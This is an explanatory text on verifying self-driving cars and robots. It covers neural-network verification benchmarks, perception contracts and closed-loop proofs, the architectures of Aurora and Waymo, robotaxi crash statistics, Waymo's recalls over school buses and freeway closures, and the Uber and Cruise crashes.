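### An agent above a learned driver

The leading robotaxis learn much of their planning from data, so they contain no list of plans like the one for cruise control. Hand-written plans would probably be worse than a learned driver at merging or passing a cyclist. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) describes a GWENDOLEN agent that controls a vehicle, but driving on a city street requires many more distinctions than the agent's programmers could write down.

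The agent could instead supervise a learned driver, which would handle the traffic while the agent decided when it may drive and what to do if something fails. The architecture of Fisher, Dennis and Webster already allows neural networks in the control layer, below the agent. Guards over learned controllers, by contrast, accept or reject individual commands many times a second. If a monitor detected weakened brakes, the agent could decide how to respond, and engineers could prove, for instance, that it never starts a motorway trip while it believes the brakes are weak. The agent would have few inputs, so checking this could be quick.

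The experiments with satellites and platoons do not test an agent with a learned driver below it, because both used conventional feedback controllers. A learned driver would also make the third step of the method harder. To conclude that the car reaches the hard shoulder, engineers need to know that the driver completes a pull-over whenever the agent orders one. For a neural network, they may have only a success rate from tests. If the agent also learned new plans, it would need to check each one before using it. Dennis and colleagues suggest building the verification technique into the agent's reasoning, though AJPF is slow enough that this would be difficult on a moving vehicle.

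Researchers still use these agents where people have to approve a robot's decisions in advance. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) chooses a BDI agent for top-level decisions because AJPF can check its code before deployment, without slowing the robot down later. It also suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so people without training in logic can compare them with what they asked for. A plant manager might then notice that "the robot eventually believes it has reached the exit" is weaker than "the robot reaches the exit".

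## Learned perception and learned driving

A rational agent's belief that the road is clear usually comes from a neural network, and, as Sifakis objected, such networks have no written requirements to verify them against. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a specification of "pedestrian" would be a formula that is true of such numbers exactly when they show a person. Nobody knows how to write that formula, because people vary in size, posture and clothing, and may be half hidden behind a car or lit from behind. If somebody did write it, the car could use it instead of the network.

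Researchers verify other properties in its place. Robustness means small changes to an image do not change the network's output. A perception contract limits the network's errors to what the controller can tolerate. A closed-loop property covers the whole machine, including its camera, network, controller and physical motion. It might require, for example, that a car always stops in time. Closed-loop properties are the closest to what people want, but they are also the hardest to prove.

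### Robustness

Suppose a network labels an image x₀ as a stop sign. The network is robust at x₀ within ε if it gives the same label to every image x that satisfies

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the image

This property is exact but weak. A network can satisfy it even when the original label is wrong. For example, a network that labels every image a stop sign is perfectly robust. The property also covers only images very close to ones the engineers already have. Rain or a new viewing angle can change many pixels by more than ε.

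*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots based on camera movements instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. The network must still recognise an object after the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A robot crossing a room exceeds these limits almost immediately.

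### Checking every input at once

No computer could try every image within even a small ε, so a verifier calculates with ranges, as in the water tank example. Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let x be a robot's distance in metres from the middle of a corridor, with negative values on the left, and let y be the speed in metres per second at which it moves back towards the middle:

h₁ = max(0, x)

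h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Each neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method finds a range for each neuron and adds the ranges. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. The property is true, but this bound doesn't prove it, because the separate ranges leave out the fact that the two neurons can never both be positive.

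One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero and y is again at most 1, which completes the proof. But each neuron that might be positive or zero can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could in principle need more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Sloping bounds often make the splitting unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property in one step. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best verifiers in 2026 combine such bounds with splitting and run the calculations on graphics processors.

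### What verifiers can settle

The standard test case for these tools is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Because the inputs are physical quantities and not pixels, engineers can write meaningful specifications, such as a requirement that the network never advise "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

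When researchers first checked ten such properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample gives the designers a specific situation to correct.

The main track of the competition contained 3,373 checks on 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. But nearly a third of the checks concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The winner's results on ACAS Xu and four sets of image networks varied much more:

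| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The traffic sign networks are the most relevant to driving, and no tool proved any of their 45 robustness properties. For at least 36 of the properties, slightly altering an image of a German road sign can change the network's label. These networks use simplified arithmetic meant for cheap hardware, so the result does not apply to every network that reads signs. VGG16 is much larger, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a property is to verify.

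The competition task closest to pedestrian detection used a reduced version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. The task was to prove that the network would keep at least one correct box around the object under any small change to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases, for images only 52 pixels wide.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The tool NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, far more than the winner. The designers of that benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always reported a proof would have scored just as well. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check.

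Building a verifier has become much easier. The competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 checks, and its developers made it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent. But faster tools alone will not close the gap to the networks in current vehicles and robots. Waymo describes its largest models as too big to run in the car, and trains smaller ones to imitate them. The smaller models still combine camera, lidar and radar data over time, whereas most of the competition's vision networks classify one small image. A proof about the large model would not apply to the small one, because the imitation is only approximate.

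Some robots are easier to verify. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater robot that follows pipes or cables. Engineers verified parts of its closed loop and the networks that label its sonar images. They still needed simulations, as well as methods that update the robot's predictions as it moves, because its designers only partly know how ocean currents disturb it.

### How wrong may perception be?

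A controller can tolerate some perception errors. The car from the discussion of guards needs 27 metres to stop from 18 m/s. If its network never overestimates the distance to an obstacle by more than 3 metres, the car can brake when the estimate falls to 30 metres. The true distance is then at least 27 metres, so the car stops in time (ignoring delays).

A perception contract puts this reasoning into a general form. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that gives, for each true state x of the machine, the set of estimates the network may produce. It must meet two conditions for every state x in an invariant region R:

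- Conformance: in every permitted environment, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the next state is also in R.

In the example, M allows any estimate up to 3 metres above the true distance. Engineers can prove correctness from the physics of braking, without looking inside the network. Conformance depends on how the network behaves in the world. Miao and colleagues explain that earlier studies could only test it on data, because real perception software depends on its surroundings in complicated ways.

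Engineers using a contract still need measurements, but they only have to measure how often the network overestimates a distance by more than 3 metres, and in what conditions, rather than how well it recognises obstacles in general. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to a drone race and to an automated landing system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 metres away down to the runway. The permitted error in the landing system depends on the aircraft's true position, so a contract could allow larger errors far from the runway than just above it.

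Miao and colleagues also use contracts while the car is driving. The car has only an estimate of the true state, so they calculate which true states could have produced that estimate. If the network estimates a distance of 30 metres and the true distance could be anything from 24 to 33, the controller acts as if it were 24 metres. A second network learns these ranges from data.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars that followed a lane and kept their distance from the vehicle ahead in varied weather. The original system broke a safety rule in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them, and the corrected runs took only 2.8 percent longer on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to failures of conformance, meaning that the learned ranges did not contain the true state.

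A missed object is harder to handle than a wrong distance estimate. In one foggy test scene, the network does not detect the vehicle ahead. To cover such cases, the contract would have to include "nothing there" as a possible estimate when a vehicle is near. But the controller would then have to treat every apparently empty road as if it might contain a vehicle, and the car could hardly move. Designers can limit the problem by setting a distance within which the network must detect every vehicle and keeping the car slow enough to stop within that distance. The guarantee then depends on the network never missing a vehicle in that range.

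A contract that agrees with the test data may still fail in another city or season. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) combines a proof about a model of the system with a check of whether the model fits the place where the system will operate. Both parts give probabilities, so the result is weaker than an absolute guarantee, but it includes evidence for an assumption that ordinary contracts leave untested.

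### A camera in the loop

Boeing's experimental taxiing system has been the main test case for verifying closed-loop systems that use a camera. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, which uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. A controller then steers the aircraft back to the line.

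Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for failures in a flight simulator and found conditions in which the aircraft left the runway entirely. They retrained the network on what they found, which eliminated several kinds of failure, but a search like this can't show that no others remain. To prove something about the whole loop, researchers need a mathematical description of what the camera would record in each position. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids images by replacing the camera and network with a model of how likely each estimate is.

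Another approach replaces the camera with a generator, a neural network that draws the view from any given position. The verifier can then propagate bounds through the generator, the perception network, the controller and the equations of motion. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) did this for a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. One network uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another sets how hard the car brakes, 20 times a second.

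They divided the combinations of distance up to 60 metres and speed up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as safe only if the car stops in time from every distance and speed in it, whatever images the generator produces along the way. With a greyscale generator from an earlier study, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The earlier study had left 3,868 cells undecided. Classifying all 10,000 cells took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

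Most of the unsafe cells probably have little to do with perception. The modeled car can slow by at most 7.9 m/s², so even with perfect information it could not stop in time from about 32 percent of the combinations of distance and speed. That is close to the 35 percent of cells that Akinwande and colleagues found unsafe. The networks therefore seem not much worse than an ideal driver, at least on the images the generator produces.

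The guarantee depends on the assumption that those images match the camera's, which is weak here. The greyscale generator's images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, and the originals came from a driving simulator, not a road. Akinwande and colleagues built a better generator for colour images, which scored 0.823 and has separate settings for physical conditions such as lighting. They have used it to settle just over 80 percent of the cells so far, in 550 hours. They state that no formal guarantee connects any of these generators to a real camera.

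More accurate perception also made the proof harder. In about 10 hours of computing, the researchers could verify 120 cells with a simple perception network. With a larger network built on attention, the mechanism behind most current language models, they verified only 10, although it estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates how much each pixel can change when objects in the scene move or turn, and propagates those limits through the controller. These changes are more realistic than pixel noise. The result depends on an assumed model of how the scene produces the image, so it does not cover an obstacle's reflection in a puddle unless the model includes the puddle.

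### Rules above a learned driver

Companies have not waited for such proofs. They choose architectures in which at least part of the system can be checked, and by their own descriptions, how much can be checked varies between companies.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has one program propose many manoeuvres and another rank them. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that the truck follows the highest-ranked proposal and repeats the process many times a second. The first program leaves out anything the truck physically could not do. The ranking comes mostly from recordings of expert drivers but also includes fixed rules, such as never leaving the roadway and never avoiding one collision by causing another.

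Aurora calls these rules invariants. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives the example of stopping at red lights, and argues that writing such a rule down is more reliable than hoping the network learns it from the Texas traffic code. Aurora leaves the network to learn how quickly to slow down after another driver cuts in, because no simple rule gives the answer.

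An engineer could check whether every chosen manoeuvre stops at the line when the system's own record shows a red light. This check depends on the record rather than the actual light. Bagnell acknowledges the dependence, noting that a rule about the roadway requires the system to have a meaningful notion of "roadway". The red-light rule also requires at least one proposed manoeuvre that obeys it. If a truck is sliding on ice towards a junction, every manoeuvre it can physically perform may cross the line, and Aurora does not explain in its posts how the system would then rank them.

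Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, claims that separate internal predictions greatly reduce the data needed for testing. If a truck fails to move off at a green light, engineers can find out whether it missed the light, misread the colour or wrongly expected another car to run a red light. They can also test how well it reads colours without trying every arrangement of traffic. This helps, but the parts are not fully independent. A tall lorry may hide the light, for example, so some tests of how the truck reads lights have to include other vehicles.

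As evidence, Aurora offers simulations of fatal tractor-trailer crashes between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022, and claims that none would have happened with its system driving. This is the company's own result, and simulating past crashes does not reveal new kinds of crashes that the system might cause. The posts contain no figures on how often the trucks satisfy the invariants.

Waymo relies more on learning. By its account, one part of its model combines sensor data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge learned from text and pictures, handles rare situations. If a vehicle is burning ahead, the vision-language model can signal that the car should take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. Another network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory.

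The model produces a map of the road as well as an explicit list of objects, so software can check whether a trajectory leaves the road or hits a listed pedestrian. But Waymo's components also exchange learned codes that have no fixed meaning for people, so the list may not contain everything that influenced the car's decision. Engineers can still check the trajectory against the list, but they can't always use the list to explain why the car chose that trajectory.

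Waymo's separate validation layer may share some of the model's errors. The network that generates the trajectory also generates signals for validating it, and Waymo does not explain how much the layer relies on them. If the network fails to detect a cyclist, that error could affect both the trajectory and the signals, and the layer could approve a trajectory that hits the cyclist. Waymo has published far more evidence from the road than from these validation checks. Its crash figures measure the performance of the whole system and can't be used to determine which properties the layer enforces.

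### End-to-end networks, alone or with a second stack

The phrase "end-to-end" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. Bagnell notes that some engineers use it for any system they can train as a whole, even one with distinct parts, which would include Waymo's. In the stricter sense, it means a single network with no meaningful intermediate results.

Engineers can still check some properties of the commands. They can limit how sharply the car steers, or use a map and the wheel sensors to keep it below 15 mph near a school. Neither check works for a rule about keeping a distance from children. For that, engineers need to test the whole car or use a closed-loop proof like the one for emergency braking, which covers one stationary obstacle.

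Aurora reports that it built and extensively tested end-to-end systems before choosing its current design. According to Bagnell, if such a system fails to move at a green light, the only remedy is to find more training data, retrain the network and hope that this fixes the problem. Urmson predicts that developers will end up adding code to the output, for instance to make the car stop fully at stop signs where human drivers roll through. Both are describing their competitors' approach, and their posts contain no measurements from Aurora's end-to-end tests. The prediction is still plausible, because a system trained on recordings of human driving will not always learn what traffic law requires.

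A Simplex design is a more systematic version of that patch. A conventional driving program, with its own object list and rules, guards the end-to-end network. Engineers can then verify, for example, that the program rejects any trajectory that would bring the car closer than the RSS distance to a vehicle on its list. The pull-over design with two verified controllers has this form, though researchers have tried it only in simulation.

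The benefit depends on how often the two programs fail together. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both programs would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if half of the misses have a shared cause, such as glare on a camera that both use, both programs would miss at least one pedestrian in 2,000. Giving the programs different sensors would help more than improving the switch.

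Chow and colleagues argue that a simple monitor will either miss some dangers or stop needlessly. Their argument also applies to the second stack, so a conventional program good enough to overrule the network in city traffic has to be a fairly complete driving system with its own learned perception.

### Robots that act on images and instructions

Many new robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produce the robot's movements. Developers usually start from a model already trained on large collections of text and images, so that the robot can handle objects and requests that its own training never included. This makes the robot more useful, but its behaviour is harder to specify because the designers no longer know what tasks people will give it.

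Proofs about the models themselves are a long way off, because the models use attention and often have billions of parameters. Akinwande and colleagues verified only 10 cells for an attention network with 1.7 million parameters. Designers therefore have to constrain what the model plans or how the robot moves.

Some systems write out a plan in words before they act. A separate program can translate the plan's steps into temporal logic and reject a plan that breaks a rule, such as "never carry a knife towards a person". This resembles checking the Care-O-bot's rules, except that each plan is new and has to be checked before the robot starts. Because the program checks only the plan's description, it may accept "put the bottle on the shelf" even if the bottle contains bleach and the shelf holds food. The robot may also not move as the plan describes.

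Limits on movement do not depend on the plan, so designers can place a safety filter, like those tested on four-legged and humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026, between a vision-language-action model and the motors. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a worker, using limits from standards for robots that work near people. Such a monitor needs only positions, so it would work the same way if a learned model moved the robot.

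A distance rule is less useful for a robot whose job involves contact. A robot that hands somebody a cup has to come within reach of their hand, and one that helps them dress has to touch them. The filter would need to distinguish wanted from unwanted contact, which brings back the problem of writing a specification for what a camera sees.

Limits on force avoid part of this problem, because a sensor in the wrist can measure force without recognising anything. Farrell and colleagues also describe a robot that passes a table leg to a person who is helping to assemble the table. The robot should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are all right, which engineers checked with formal verification, simulation and other tests. The same three conditions could govern the gripper of a robot run by a vision-language-action model, regardless of the model's plan. Pressure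 is easy to measure, but the robot has to estimate gaze from images, so the gaze condition needs its own perception contract.

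## Accident rates and rule violations in deployed robotaxis

No published proof covers a whole robotaxi, so outsiders must judge these cars mainly by their record on the road. Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, yet they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. A low crash rate doesn't rule out such violations because it is an average over millions of miles, while a built-in property has to hold on every trip that meets its assumptions. For example, a car could pass every stopped school bus it met for years without hitting a child, and its crash rate would not change.

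### Waymo's crash comparison

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its figures imply roughly these numbers, with some crashes appearing in several rows:

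| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

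The Waymo counts come from crash reports that NHTSA requires from every company operating driverless cars. For the human figures, Waymo's researchers combined police crash records with estimates of miles driven, and gave more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drive most. The weighting matters because the human rate of injury crashes in the comparison is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

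Both sides of the comparison include crashes regardless of fault. This may be why rear-end crashes fell least, since even a carefully driven car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

Three serious crashes are too few to support an exact percentage. The usual 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the company lists the crashes so others can repeat the calculation. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. The reduction was still 90 percent against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the vehicles explains little of it.

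The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo can't compare its cars with only sober, attentive drivers because the number of miles such people drive isn't available. The comparison therefore shows an improvement on average human driving, which is a lower standard than careful driving.

Some robotaxi trips also have nobody on board, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Waymo answers that airbags deploy in an empty car too, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes. The company leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records treat human drivers the same way. If somebody swerved around a stalled robotaxi and hit a cyclist, the crash would not count. Waymo also leaves out freeways, because it has driven too few miles on them.

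These limits don't seem large enough to account for a reduction of this size on city streets. But the table doesn't count a robotaxi that passes a school bus while children are crossing unless it hits someone.

### How many miles a death rate needs

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 how many miles such a comparison would take. Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate of λ per mile, each independent of the others. The chance of having none in n miles is

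e^(−λn)

In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A fleet with the same rate would have a 5 percent chance of driving n miles without a death when

n = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

After 275 million miles without a fatal crash, a developer could claim with 95 percent confidence that its fleet is no deadlier than human drivers.

Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car and died after another vehicle hit them. One fatal crash raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

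Leaving out crashes that the robotaxis did not cause seems fair, provided the human crash rate also leaves out crashes that the driver did not cause. If that halved the human rate, a fleet that had caused no deaths would need to drive 550 million miles, instead of 275 million, to show that it causes deaths no more often than human drivers do.

The distance needed also depends on what the human rate counts. The RAND figure counts deaths, while Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed car per 100. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes would raise the human rate and shorten the distance needed. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent, however, would require data from about 96 fatal crashes, which would take a fleet 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate.

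Software updates undermine the calculation more seriously, because it assumes that λ never changes. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet needs about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and its developer will probably update the software many times in that time. No version has enough miles on its own, and if engineers pool the versions, as Waymo mostly does, good results from old software can hide a fault in the new. Waymo therefore evaluates each new release separately before deployment instead of relying on the pooled figures to approve it.

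### School buses

In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. Its cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's signals were still active. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

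The first known case was on September 22, soon after most of the fleet received the release. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Perception seems to have worked in these cases, since the cars had begun to respond to the bus. The fault was in the planner, which could rank keeping out of the way above waiting. If the designers had ranked waiting higher, as a rulebook allows, the wrong prediction would not have mattered. Waymo describes its fix as this kind of change. The old priorities had caused no known problems until the prediction software changed.

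In the incident that led NHTSA to investigate in October 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street next to a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). A rule that covers only cars approaching on the bus's own road, like the formalised Texas rule, would not apply to this car until it had left the side street. NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria its cars used to decide whether they could pass a bus.

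Another violation occurred in Austin on January 12, 2026, two months after the fix. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

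Here the design relied on the assistant to answer correctly. Waymo could instead have the car wait until its own sensors also show that the signals are off, so that one person's mistake cannot release it. But a car that wrongly detects active signals on a parked bus might then block the lane even after a person correctly tells it to go.

By mid-January, Austin's school district had counted 24 violations. It again asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo had refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in December because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

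On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes this reply and notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

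Waymo's reply is some evidence of improvement, but citations are an incomplete measure. The incident of September 22, 2025 did not lead to a citation, and schools were closed for much of the summer of 2026. A better measure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars pass illegally. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each car had encountered, which is the count needed to calculate that share.

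The calculation for fatal crashes also works for stopped buses, and the evidence would take far less driving to collect. If cars running one version of the software met 3,000 stopped buses and passed none illegally, Waymo could claim with 95 percent confidence that this version fails at fewer than one bus in 1,000. Three thousand buses is little more than one for each of the 2,895 cars in the query.

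### Closed freeway lanes

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California highways. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and decided in June to recall the software of 3,871 cars.

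Waymo states in its NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures, which points to a perception fault. It says the Bay Area cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning fault and the second is a perception fault, and Waymo did not state how many of the seven cars had each.

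The remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one. It also improved its procedures for identifying planned closures. Keeping the cars away from known closures works even if their cameras miss the signs, but it doesn't help when a road crew closes a lane without notice.

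Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

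On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, which the article lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the department that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

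The public statements about the order do not explain why the three cars entered the closure. The cars may have failed to recognise it, or the new priorities may still have been wrong. In either case, the June remedy did not establish the property "never enter a closed lane". The department's concern remains even though there were no collisions, because road workers rely on the lane staying empty.

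### Floodwater and police signals

The fault is easier to identify in a recall from May 2026. On April 20, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water was impassable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads, which is a planning error, since the perception system had correctly detected the hazard.

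Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain. It changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This protected passengers before engineers had a permanent fix. But safety then depended on Waymo predicting where water would collect, because a car that met a flood elsewhere could still drive into it.

In late November 2026, Waymo issued another recall, over police hand signals. A car that disobeys an officer may have missed the gesture, or its rules may have given a traffic light or lane marking priority over it. Engineers can tell which by checking whether the car's internal record contained the gesture.

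### Requirements that Uber and Cruise missed

In each of the Waymo recalls, the company had at least intended the car to respond to the hazard. Uber's test car had no intended response to the situation in which it killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, Uber had not designed the system to consider pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

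The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away, and braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it in about 32 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, braking was held off by a one-second delay that Uber had added to prevent needless emergency stops. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

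Uber relied on a human operator to step in, and the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributing. The software also had no rule for pedestrians who, like Herzberg, crossed outside a crosswalk, so verifying every rule Uber had written about pedestrians at crosswalks would not have revealed whether the car could respond safely to her.

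Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, required its cars to pull over after a side impact, with no exception for when a person was trapped underneath. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too and stopped. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

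Pulling over is the wrong fallback when somebody may be under the car. Cruise had published figures showing that its cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but nobody could have detected this fault from those figures because it appeared only after a rare kind of collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash.

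## Safety cases, standards and engineering practice

Crash rates did not reveal the requirements that Uber and Cruise had missed. To find such gaps before a crash, an outsider needs to know what the developer claims about the machine and what evidence supports each claim. A safety case sets out both in a structured argument for one stated use. In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, written for the self-driving truck company Aurora, Beuse and Lieu (2023) say that engineers have long written safety cases for oil platforms, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, but that the method is new to the car industry. They consider a claim baseless unless evidence supports it, and they see little value in evidence that isn't tied to a claim.

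### A safety case for one rule

A safety case is usually structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence at the end of each branch. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses the Goal Structuring Notation, which dates from 1998. The notation has separate symbols for assumptions and for the context in which a claim applies, so readers can find both next to the claim that depends on them.

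Suppose a robotaxi company wants to show a regulator that its cars obey the school bus rule. Its main claim might be that cars running the current software illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. The company could argue that a car breaks the rule only if it fails to detect the signals, decides wrongly or follows a wrong instruction:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects active signals in time to stop | Engineers list whatever can hide or blur a bus, such as glare, rain and lorries, and test each condition | Simulations, with road recordings to check that the simulated buses look real |
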